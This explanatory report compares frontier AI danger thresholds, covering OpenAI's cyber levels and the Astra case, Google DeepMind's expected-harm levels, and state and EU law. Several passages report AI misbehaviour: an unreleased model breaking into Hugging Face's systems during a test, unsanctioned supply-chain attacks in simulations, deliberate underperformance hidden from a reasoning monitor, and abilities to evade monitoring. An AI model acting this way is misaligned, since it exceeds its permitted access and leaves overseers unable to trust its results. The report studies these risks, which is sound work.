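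A model reaches the High level when it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which it could do by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The danger at this level is more attacks of the kinds that already happen. At the Critical level, OpenAI worries about unprecedented attacks, in which a single actor might hack military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself.

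Neither level refers to novices or experts, although OpenAI's biology thresholds in the same document do. Human skill may still matter for the High level, because a shortage of skilled attackers is presumably one of the bottlenecks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High wording requires automation, so it could miss a model that massively boosts human attackers without replacing them. But OpenAI wrote "including by automating", which allows for other ways of removing bottlenecks. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) also describes a High model as one that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, which would cover such a boost.

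### From High to Critical in seven months

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of evaluations. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

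The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model only until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. Some training and testing continued under the stricter controls while many other workloads stayed paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Whether this satisfied the framework depends on when the safeguards counted as "specified", and OpenAI could argue that it had specified them on 7 August. Part of the slowdown resulted from a separate incident in July, when a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards and did not restart its largest run until 28 August.

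In *Path to Astra*, announced on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model had the dangerous cyber ability. This went further than its 2025 decision on biology, when it had no definitive evidence that its model had the dangerous ability. OpenAI also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, and began releasing the model two days later. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with access for vetted defenders to follow.

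### OpenAI's evidence

According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI retired two sets of tests for the High level, including its capture-the-flag challenges, because recent models scored too well for the results to be informative.

On one of the replacements, ExploitBench, Astra scored 100 percent even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The test covers 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs websites' code, and OpenAI suspects that Astra had memorized some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled another known flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had reported before.

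The two models also differed on tests that are harder to pass from memory:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing programs without their source code, solved within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular's challenges on real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's multi-stage attacks, average success | 27% | 59% |

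The most direct evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the software's source code, web access and common research tools, and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also completed an attack on the operating system within 12 hours. *Path to Astra* didn't mention the incomplete copy of the browser, which OpenAI disclosed in the system card two days later. The result still holds because the adapted attack worked on the official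 release, but the episode shows how much a claim about a "hardened" target can depend on the exact version.

### What outside testers found

Irregular found that Astra could attack a range of real systems, including phones and databases, and concluded that its offensive use could pose meaningful risk. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest band. In one successful browser test, Irregular had switched off a protection that an attacker would normally also have to defeat.

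This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's result. OpenAI may have given the model more time and more copies of itself, or Irregular may reserve "fully hardened" for systems that are better defended than a standard browser. Seven failures are also too few to show that the model can't solve such challenges. If Astra had an independent 20 percent chance of solving each one, it would still fail all seven about 21 percent of the time (0.8⁷).

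UK AISI's published findings on Astra mostly concern how far people can monitor and trust the model. According to the OpenAI system card, the institute found that Astra followed restrictions on what it wrote in its reasoning 93 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. The institute concluded that these abilities could help the model evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would do so.

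Evaluators read a model's reasoning partly to check that it is trying its best. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI had instructed both models to do this, so the result is not evidence that Astra hides its abilities unprompted. But it does make a future model's failure on a cyber test weaker evidence that the model is below the threshold, although a working attack is still evidence of ability.

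On 28 September UK AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or suppliers they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had found the opposite in its own tests. In one modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did. Astra's behaviour seems to depend heavily on the situation. These results concern Astra's inclinations, and the Critical threshold covers only capabilities, so they don't affect whether Astra meets it. They do matter for the safeguards, which OpenAI requires to protect against the model's own unauthorised actions as well as malicious users.

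### What the wording leaves open

Removing human tiers from the threshold avoids arguments about who counts as an expert, but evaluators still have to interpret nearly every other word.

OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". Its experts' tests covered a browser and an operating system, and Irregular's included other kinds of target. Astra solved 86 challenges, which is many in absolute terms but only 38 percent of the total. Some of those solutions may have used known flaws, which Irregular's rules allow. OpenAI explains the danger in terms of exploits for "all software", which is a far higher standard than "many" systems.

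OpenAI also doesn't specify how well defended a "hardened" target must be. The Critical threshold refers to "hardened" targets, which are presumably better defended than the "reasonably hardened" ones in the High threshold, but OpenAI doesn't define the difference. Astra has succeeded against a hardened target if the term means the official version of a major browser, but Irregular's tests provide no example of success if it means what Irregular calls fully hardened.

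Severity measures how much damage a flaw allows. Taken literally, "all severity levels" would exclude a model that found only the most damaging flaws, even though such a model would be dangerous. OpenAI probably means that the model's abilities must extend to the most severe flaws. Astra meets that requirement more easily, since Irregular reports that it found a way to take control of a common database program over a network.

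It is harder to judge whether the test targets represent "real-world critical systems". Hospitals and factories run ordinary operating systems, so an attack on such a system could matter there. But the tests took place in a laboratory, and a real organisation also has staff who watch for intruders. Military and industrial systems may run software whose source code an attacker can't get. Astra's score on programs without source code suggests that it could still understand such software, though understanding a program is only part of attacking it.

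The framework allows tools but doesn't mention dozens of copies working together, so it is unclear how much of the surrounding system counts as part of the model. If all 64 assistants had worked throughout the 41-hour browser test, they would have put in 2,624 hours, more than a person's full-time working year. The actual total was probably lower, since 64 was a maximum. A single copy might have failed in the same 41 hours. Including the assistants makes sense if attackers could run them too, but then a model's level depends partly on the software and computing power around it. Better software could later make an older model meet the threshold without further training.

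It was also not entirely clear whether Astra had worked "without human intervention". The experts gave Astra no technical help, but they noticed that the first browser lacked protections and told the model to try again. An attacker with no expertise might have missed the problem and ended up with an attack that failed on the public version. But such an attacker could also have tried it and told the model that it failed.

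### Shorter versions of the threshold

OpenAI and the press have described the first route to the Critical level in several ways. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* covered the August announcement, and Kovacs's (2026) *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* covered the September one.

| Version | Targets | Severity of flaws | Human involvement |
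|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, April 2025 | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | "All severity levels" | "Without human intervention" |
| OpenAI, 7 August 2026 | Same | Same | Same |
| Help Net Security, August | "Secure systems" | Not mentioned | "Independently" |
| OpenAI, 1 September | "Many well-protected systems" | Not mentioned | "Without a person guiding each step" |
| Kovacs, September | "Many well-defended systems" | Not mentioned | "Independently" |

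OpenAI's August version matches the framework's almost word for word but leaves out the reference to tools. The summary of 1 September restores it with the phrase "with the right tools and access", but is otherwise easier to satisfy. It would cover a well-protected phone, which is not necessarily a critical system, and would let a person guide half the steps, provided they did not guide every one. OpenAI included the fuller wording further down the same post, so it had not replaced the official test. But it repeated the summary at launch with only small changes, and most people probably read that version.

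The September summary also resembles OpenAI's description of the High level from the previous December, which included models that could develop working exploits for unknown flaws in "well-defended systems". The main differences are that a Critical model must do this across many systems and largely by itself. The December description was stricter in requiring attacks that work remotely. Astra's attack on the operating system needed an existing account on the machine, so that attack alone would not have met this requirement.

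Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also changed what the level describes from capability to risk, reporting that Astra represents a "critical" cybersecurity risk. The threshold measures capability before safeguards, and OpenAI maintains that its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release.

### A task as the anchor

Evaluators can test a threshold defined by a task more directly than one defined by a skill tier. A high score on a virology exam doesn't show that a model can help a novice, but a working attack on a current browser demonstrates the dangerous ability. If nobody knew about the flaw, the model can't have memorised the attack. This probably explains why OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in less than four weeks, while the companies' judgements about biology have stayed uncertain for more than a year.

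A task-based threshold also works well for models with uneven skills. Astra is much better at finding and exploiting flaws than at avoiding detection, which it managed in about half of Irregular's attempts. Evaluators comparing it with a human expert would have to decide how much this weakness matters. They can ignore the weakness when applying the first route to the Critical level, which doesn't require stealth. That makes the verdict simpler but could overstate the danger to a target whose defenders would notice and stop the attack.

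The tests behind such a threshold become outdated quickly, as ExploitBench and the two retired sets show. The targets change too. If defenders use models like Astra to find and repair flaws, browsers will be harder to attack in 2027 than in 2026, and a model that meets the threshold now might not meet it then. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure present danger, but it means that a threshold that looks absolute depends on how good the world's defences are at the time.

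Critical is also the highest level, so the threshold can't distinguish Astra from a far more capable successor. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but its November account of how it manages risk attributes this to needing more time to meet its safety standards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thinks the whole framework no longer fits the systems it is building.

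A model can do great harm without completing the task in the Critical threshold. Attackers often don't need to defeat hardened systems, because many organisations run old software or have staff who can be tricked into giving up a password. A model that made such attacks easy and common might not qualify as Critical. The High level should cover some of these cases because it concerns scale, but it requires weaker safeguards. The framework mentions deceiving people as part of an attack only under long-range autonomy, which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for.

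The threshold also leaves out how many people would gain the ability, which was the main reason for having a novice tier. A model would meet the threshold whether its autonomous attack cost a few hundred dollars in computing or millions, although far more people could afford the cheaper attack. Irregular estimated that Astra's successful attacks cost about a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, if both models have the same price per token. OpenAI considers how widely the ability would spread separately, when it designs safeguards. For scenarios such as an attack on the financial system, it assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort that well-resourced attackers and smaller operations would need.

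## Google DeepMind's thresholds based on expected harm

OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold leaves out how many people could afford to use a dangerous ability. That number strongly affects expected harm, the damage an attack would do multiplied by the chance of the attack. Google DeepMind has used expected harm in its misuse thresholds since September 2025, when it published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026.

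### The wording

To set a Critical Capability Level, Google looks for the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and asks what minimum abilities the model would need. There is one level for each of three types of misuse:

| Misuse | Who gets the help | What the model provides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Uplift "in reference scenarios" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
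| Cyberattacks | Not stated | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Same |
| Manipulation | Not stated | The ability to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Same |

"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. The framework's glossary doesn't define "severe", and none of the three levels includes a number.

The phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by one in 10,000. The additional expected harm is 10 deaths a year. The model is below the level if the expected harm itself has to be severe, but it has reached the level if it only has to add to the expected harm from severe attacks. Under the second reading, evaluators would still need a minimum increase, which Google doesn't give, because almost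 any model that is useful to scientists might add a little to that risk.

The weapons level describes attackers by their resources, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's novice thresholds describe them by their training. Google doesn't define "low to medium resourced", but resources presumably include money, equipment and staff. A virologist working alone on her savings has few resources but isn't a novice. A wealthy group may have too many resources for Google's level even if it has no trained scientists. The sect Aum Shinrikyo might also have had too many, although a lack of skill may have held it back.

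Referring to actors' resources also helps to show who could steal the model. Google reasons that actors with low to medium resources are unlikely to threaten the weights as seriously as attackers at the third level of RAND's scale, such as cybercrime groups. It therefore recommends security at RAND's second level, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. It recommends the same for the cyber level because defenders could automate their work too, although it accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model.

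### Earlier versions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) was more specific about abilities. A model reached the weapons level if it could significantly assist "a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols with both peaceful and harmful uses, substantially increasing the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. One cyber level covered models that drastically cut the cost of attacking poorly defended organisations. The other covered models whose help cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold.

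A tenfold reduction is a demanding standard, because a single step that the model can't help with may prevent it. If that step accounts for a fifth of an attack's cost, the total can't fall more than fivefold, even if everything else becomes free. But because the standard is a number, evaluators can compare an estimate with it.

Version 3.0 replaced these standards with expected harm. Google also widened "low-resourced" to "low to medium resourced" and dropped the separate level for attacks on poorly defended organisations. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance.

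The change affected how Google judged its models. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for the weapons level, an early warning that a model may soon reach that level. Google at first could not rule out that the model had already reached the level, but later concluded that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, did better than Deep Think on one set of biology tests and about as well on the Virology Capabilities Test. Yet it did not reach the alert threshold under version 3.0, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

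That may be right, since a model can get better at biology without making an attack more likely. But Google in effect switched off a warning while the models were improving, based on harm estimates it describes as highly uncertain. It still kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

### The Tracked Capability Level

Version 3.1 added a lower level for weapons, which Google calls a Tracked Capability Level. A model reaches this level if it gives low to medium resourced actors uplift that creates a "material risk" of attacks with "significant but not severe harm". Version 3.1 has no equivalent level for cyberattacks or manipulation.

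A model at either weapons level needs safeguards, and Google must review the remaining risk before releasing it. Only the Critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the lower level because it prompts Google to manage risks before they become severe. But it objects that Google doesn't explain how significant and severe harm differ in practice. The gap could be large, since one of OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm starts at more than 50 deaths and the other at thousands. Google's evaluators might have to decide whether an attack that killed 500 people belonged to the Tracked or the Critical level, which have different consequences for the model.

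### Placing a model

Google makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the model's capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* relies on the assessment of the previous version, Gemini 3.7 Flash, because the company found no meaningful new capabilities.

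The assessment starts from the reference scenarios, in which particular attackers try to cause harm in stages. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google drew its weapons scenarios from published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It estimated the harm in each scenario, mainly to decide which to prioritise.

Google then runs what it calls early-warning tests. Multiple-choice exams are the simplest, and Google treats the knowledge they cover as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. Open-ended questions test whether the model's answers are detailed enough to act on. In the most realistic tests, experts work through a scenario stage by stage, trying to get help from the model that the attacker couldn't find on the web.

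Comparing a model's answers with what is on the web can decide the result. Gemini 3 Pro's answers about nuclear weapons were generally accurate and actionable, but they contained little new information, so the experts found minimal uplift. They might have reached the opposite verdict if they had judged only whether the answers were actionable, without comparing them with the web.

Google compares the results with the alert threshold, which it sets slightly below the Critical level to allow for progress that a model might make before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and usually adds safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the Critical level and its risks are acceptable, it may instead change the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the old threshold was badly placed, but it also means that Google can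 respond to an alert by making future alerts less likely.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, gives these results under version 3.1:

| Level | Alert threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, Tracked | None | Not reached |
| Weapons, Critical | Reached | Not reached |
| Cyberattacks, Critical | Reached | Not reached |
| Manipulation, Critical | Not reached | Not reached |

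Some of the experts who tested the model on weapons got accurate and actionable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google still ruled out the Critical level "with reasonable confidence", because average scores were modest and the model needed "explicit expert steering" to provide some details.

The model came close enough to the Critical weapons level to trigger an alert but did not reach the lower Tracked level. This is odd, because if the two levels measured the same ability, a model should reach the Tracked level well before it nears the Critical one. The levels may involve different scenarios, such as a chemical attack for significant harm and an engineered pathogen for severe harm, and a model could be better at helping with the second. Or the alert threshold may be far below the Critical level. Google's explanations don't settle this. Google says the model lacks the depth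 needed to complete "priority harm journeys", which is hard to reconcile with some experts getting what they needed for every stage, unless the experts supplied much of that depth themselves.

The result seems to have been less clear for Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger model whose safety report Google published in October 2026. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that the summary of its safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds". In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google said it applied safeguards to any model for which it couldn't rule out a Critical level, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their novice thresholds. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind also considers whether the model recognised the weapons tests as tests and deliberately did badly on them.

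### Stating a maximum risk

Google specifies the type of harm it wants to prevent but not how much harm would be too much. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss thresholds that do state an amount. For example, a rule could cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage. A rule could also limit the expected amount of harm. They consider such risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably.

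An invented example shows both the appeal and the difficulty. Suppose that evaluators estimate expected deaths from one type of attack:

expected deaths a year = attempts a year × chance that each succeeds × deaths per success

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 2 | 1% | 10,000 | 200 |
| With the model | 3 | 2% | 10,000 | 600 |

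The model adds 400 expected deaths a year. If the limit is 1,000, the model is below it, at least for this type of attack.

A trial can measure how much the model improves people's chances of success, but not how many more people it would encourage to try. If the number of attempts stayed at two, the better chance of success would add only 200 of the 400 extra deaths. The other 200 come from the third attempt, by someone who would not have tried without the model.

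The number of attempts is also the input that evaluators know least about, because such attacks are rare and the people planning them hide what they are doing. Even published estimates of how many people have the skills to make a virus differ by a factor of six. If the true number of attempts is ten times higher or lower, both with and without the model, the results are:

| Attempts without the model | Attempts with the model | Additional expected deaths a year | Verdict |
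|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 40 | Below the limit |
| 2 | 3 | 400 | Below the limit |
| 20 | 30 | 4,000 | Above the limit |

The model and the help it gives each attacker are the same in every row. The verdict changes because of a fact about the world that no test of the model could reveal. A tenfold error in the estimated number of deaths per successful attack would have the same effect.

A limit on the probability of a successful attack can give a different result from a limit on expected deaths. With the original figures, the model raises the chance of at least one successful attack in a year from about 2 percent (1 − 0.99²) to about 6 percent (1 − 0.98³). That increase would be well over a limit of one percentage point, even though the model passes the limit on expected deaths. A probability limit also needs a minimum size of harm, because the probability rises by the same amount whether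 each successful attack kills 100 people or 100,000. Evaluators then have to judge only whether an attack would exceed that minimum, which is easier than estimating how many people would die.

### Can uncertain estimates bind a company?

A company that wants to release the model in this example could use the middle row of the table, a critic could use the last, and neither could prove the other wrong. Even a strict-looking limit of 1,000 deaths might constrain the company less than a vague capability threshold would, because the company could meet the limit by choosing convenient assumptions.

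Google acknowledges that its weapons estimates are uncertain because historical and empirical data are lacking, but it still finds them useful for judging the rough size of the harm and ranking scenarios. For AI research, where there is no historical data at all, it doesn't try to estimate the harm numerically.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that a company define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and, for now, base its decisions primarily on the capability thresholds. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds could play a more direct part.

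In the example, evaluators can work backwards from the limit of 1,000 additional deaths. With three attempts a year, the model reaches the limit when it raises the chance of success to 4 percent:

3 × 0.04 × 10,000 − 200 = 1,000

A model would then reach the capability threshold if it gave attackers a 4 percent chance of success. Evaluators could look for signs of this in trials on harmless tasks, and they would not need to re-estimate the number of attackers for each model.

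This doesn't remove the uncertainty. With 20 attempts without the model and 30 with it, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1 percent, which attackers in the example reach without any help. But the company has to choose the number of attempts before it knows which of its models the threshold will hold back, and it can publish the number so that others can challenge it. This may not improve the estimate, but it makes the estimate harder to adjust when a valuable model is waiting for release.

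Companies still have an interest in choosing lenient numbers at the start, and the decision about how many additional deaths are acceptable affects far more people than a company's staff. These are both reasons to agree with Koessler and colleagues that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

Google has adopted only part of this approach. It defines its levels by expected harm, but its framework states neither a maximum amount of harm nor the ability that would produce that harm. Its experts have to connect test results to expected harm for each model, in what the Gemini 3 Pro report calls a "holistic, expert-led decision". Google's levels are therefore hard to evaluate, which is the main disadvantage of risk thresholds, and they lack the benefit of a stated limit.

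### Estimating the cost of cyberattacks

Google uses more explicit numbers for cyberattacks. For the Gemini 3 Pro assessment, it studied at least ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, data theft and state espionage. It divided each attack into seven phases, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's goal. One or two specialists per case estimated the cost of each phase, and Google estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

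Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $600,000 goes on phases where a model could do 80 percent of the work at almost no cost. The total falls to about $520,000, roughly half:

$600,000 × 0.2 + $400,000 = $520,000

Google DeepMind then uses difficult practice challenges to estimate how much a model cuts these costs. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set but did not solve any of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the Critical level.

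This method is easier to check than a general impression of danger, but it doesn't produce an estimate of expected harm. That would also require estimating how many more attacks would happen if each cost $520,000 instead of $1 million. There might be hardly any more if the attackers are states with large budgets, or many more if criminal groups have been waiting for the cost to fall. The case studies also can't show how often such attacks fail, because Google chose them for their high impact.

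### Skill inside the estimate

Human skill is missing from the wording of Google's misuse levels, but evaluators need it to estimate who would attempt an attack and who would succeed. The earlier example treated all attackers alike. The same totals could come from a mixture of people with and without scientific training:

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
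| Trained, without the model | 0.5 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Trained, with the model | 0.5 | 6% | 0.03 |
| Untrained, without the model | 1.5 | 0% | 0 |
| Untrained, with the model | 2.5 | 1.2% | 0.03 |

If each successful attack kills 10,000 people, the model adds 100 expected deaths a year through trained attackers and 300 through untrained ones. An untrained attacker with the model is still a fifth as likely to succeed as a trained one, but the untrained group accounts for three quarters of the additional harm because it is larger, gains more from the model and makes the only additional attempt. If the model helped only people who already knew what to ask, the additional harm would fall from 400 expected deaths a year to 100.

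Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users but had minimal and sometimes negative value for people with less training. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices, apparently the one by Hong and colleagues. To test cyberattack capabilities, Google uses challenges at the level of an experienced professional. In the manipulation level, people matter mainly as targets, so the estimate depends less on the attacker's skill than on how easily the model can influence the people who talk to it.

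Google also placed Gemini 3.7 Flash below the Critical level for weapons partly because the model needed a skilled expert to steer it. That reason fits a novice threshold better than a threshold about resources. The virologist working alone on her savings is a low-resourced actor, and she could steer the model. The need for an expert lowers the expected harm only if few people like her would attempt an attack. Tests of the model can't confirm that, because it depends on people's intentions.

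## Skill levels and computing power in law

Google doesn't mention human skill in its misuse levels, but several governments have included it in legal texts. Some legal thresholds decide which developers a law covers, usually by the computing power used in training or by revenue. Others define the harm that developers must guard against. Skill usually matters only for this second kind, which may refer to expertise, deaths or damage.

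### The figures

| | Models covered, by operations in training | Extra duties for | Harm defined as | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Above 10²⁶, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | No separate group | No figure | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Developers with revenue above $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | In force since January 2026 |
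| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same | Same | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ | No revenue test | No figure | These duties have applied since August 2025 |

An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros.

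Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. An earlier version of New York's law used different figures. It covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The full text of California's law is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

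The change from spending to revenue affects which companies have the most duties. A start-up that spent $2 billion on computing but sold nothing would have been a large developer under New York's earlier test, but isn't one under any of the three current laws. In California it would still have to publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework. The law's fines apply only to large developers.

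The definition of harm also leaves out some serious cases. The deaths or damage must come from a single incident, so ten attacks that killed 20 people each would not qualify, despite the 200 deaths in total. OpenAI's novice threshold partly concerns more frequent attacks with known weapons, and the state definitions would not cover that danger if each attack stayed small. Even a large fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

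### Non-experts, experts and barriers to entry

The definition of a dangerous model in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), quoted by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, included "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This was close to a novice threshold, although the order did not specify how little a non-expert had to know. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His 2026 order creates a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary government oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

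California's law instead refers to the quality of the help a model gives. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the deaths, injuries or damage in the table through one of three kinds of conduct. One is "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of any of the four types of weapon covered by the executive order. The same clause appears in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. None of the three laws defines "expert-level".

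The executive order and the state laws can give opposite results. A model that helps only experienced weapons scientists, but helps them as well as another specialist would, gives expert-level help without lowering the barrier for non-experts. If a crude chemical weapon requires only undergraduate chemistry, a model that teaches that chemistry to someone who has never studied it lowers the barrier for a non-expert, but a court might not call its help expert-level, even if the weapon could injure hundreds of people.

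The EU's wording is broader. It refers to barriers to entry, which can include money, equipment and secrecy as well as skill. A recital in the AI Act gives lower barriers to entry for weapons development as an example of the risks from general-purpose models, though recitals only explain a law's purpose and create no duties. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, also treats lower barriers as a systemic risk. OpenAI, in a framework written partly to meet the Code, describes the risk as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the potential impact of an attack. The reference to impact also covers attackers who are already experts and would use a model to cause more harm.

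Of the three kinds of conduct in the state laws, only the first mentions skill. The second covers cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The third covers a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A model that coached thousands of beginners through cyberattacks might not meet the definition, because the beginners would be supervising each attack.

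Some summaries misstate how the expert-level clause fits into the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists expert-level assistance and mass harm as separate alternatives, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* does the same for Illinois. Under the laws, expert-level assistance counts only if it also risks contributing to the required deaths, injuries or damage. For example, expert-level help with a weapon that could injure at most ten people and cause less than $1 billion in property damage would meet the definition in the summaries but not the one in the laws.

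### A model that fails at one essential step

Suppose a model answers 19 out of 20 questions about making a weapon as well as a specialist would, but gives the wrong answer about a step that nobody can skip. There are at least three ways to decide whether its assistance is expert-level:

- By its average quality, it probably is, since 95 percent of the answers meet the standard.
- By the help a competent specialist would give with the whole project, it isn't, because the specialist would have got the user past the essential step.
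- By its contribution to any part of the project, it is, because someone can assist with a weapon without making all of it.

The third reading seems closest to the text, which refers to "assistance in the creation or release", not a complete set of instructions. A human specialist who advised on 19 steps and was wrong about one would still have given expert assistance. Experts also make many mistakes. The virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test averaged about 22 percent, so a model could be "expert-level" by that standard and still get most of the questions wrong.

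The failed step matters more for the other half of the definition, the risk of mass harm. If it stops everyone from finishing the weapon, the model's advice can't contribute to an attack. But some users may be able to get past it:

| User | Likely result | Could this be a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A science graduate working alone | Follows the wrong advice and fails | Probably not |
| A group that includes a specialist in the missing step | Corrects the mistake and continues | Yes |
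| A graduate who also has a second model that can do the step | May get past it by comparing the answers | Yes |

The law does not specify a user, but evaluators have to assume one to judge the risk. A developer could argue that very few people would have both the missing skill and the intention to attack. Critics could reply that a few such people are foreseeable among millions of users. The word "material" leaves open how large the risk must be.

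The definition also sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that is available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The baseline therefore includes textbooks and websites but not rival chatbots. Unlike OpenAI's baseline, which is fixed at 2021, this one rises as public information improves.

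It isn't clear how this exclusion applies to advice that combines public facts. Each of the 19 correct answers might appear in a different journal article, while the model selects and orders them and adapts them to the user's equipment. The developer could argue that every fact was public, and a prosecutor could reply that no public source contained anything similar to the whole conversation. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger when the hard part is finding and combining the facts.

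### Who would decide

Large developers in California must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they manage that risk. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't require an official to agree that a model is safe before its release, and it doesn't prohibit models that provide expert-level assistance.

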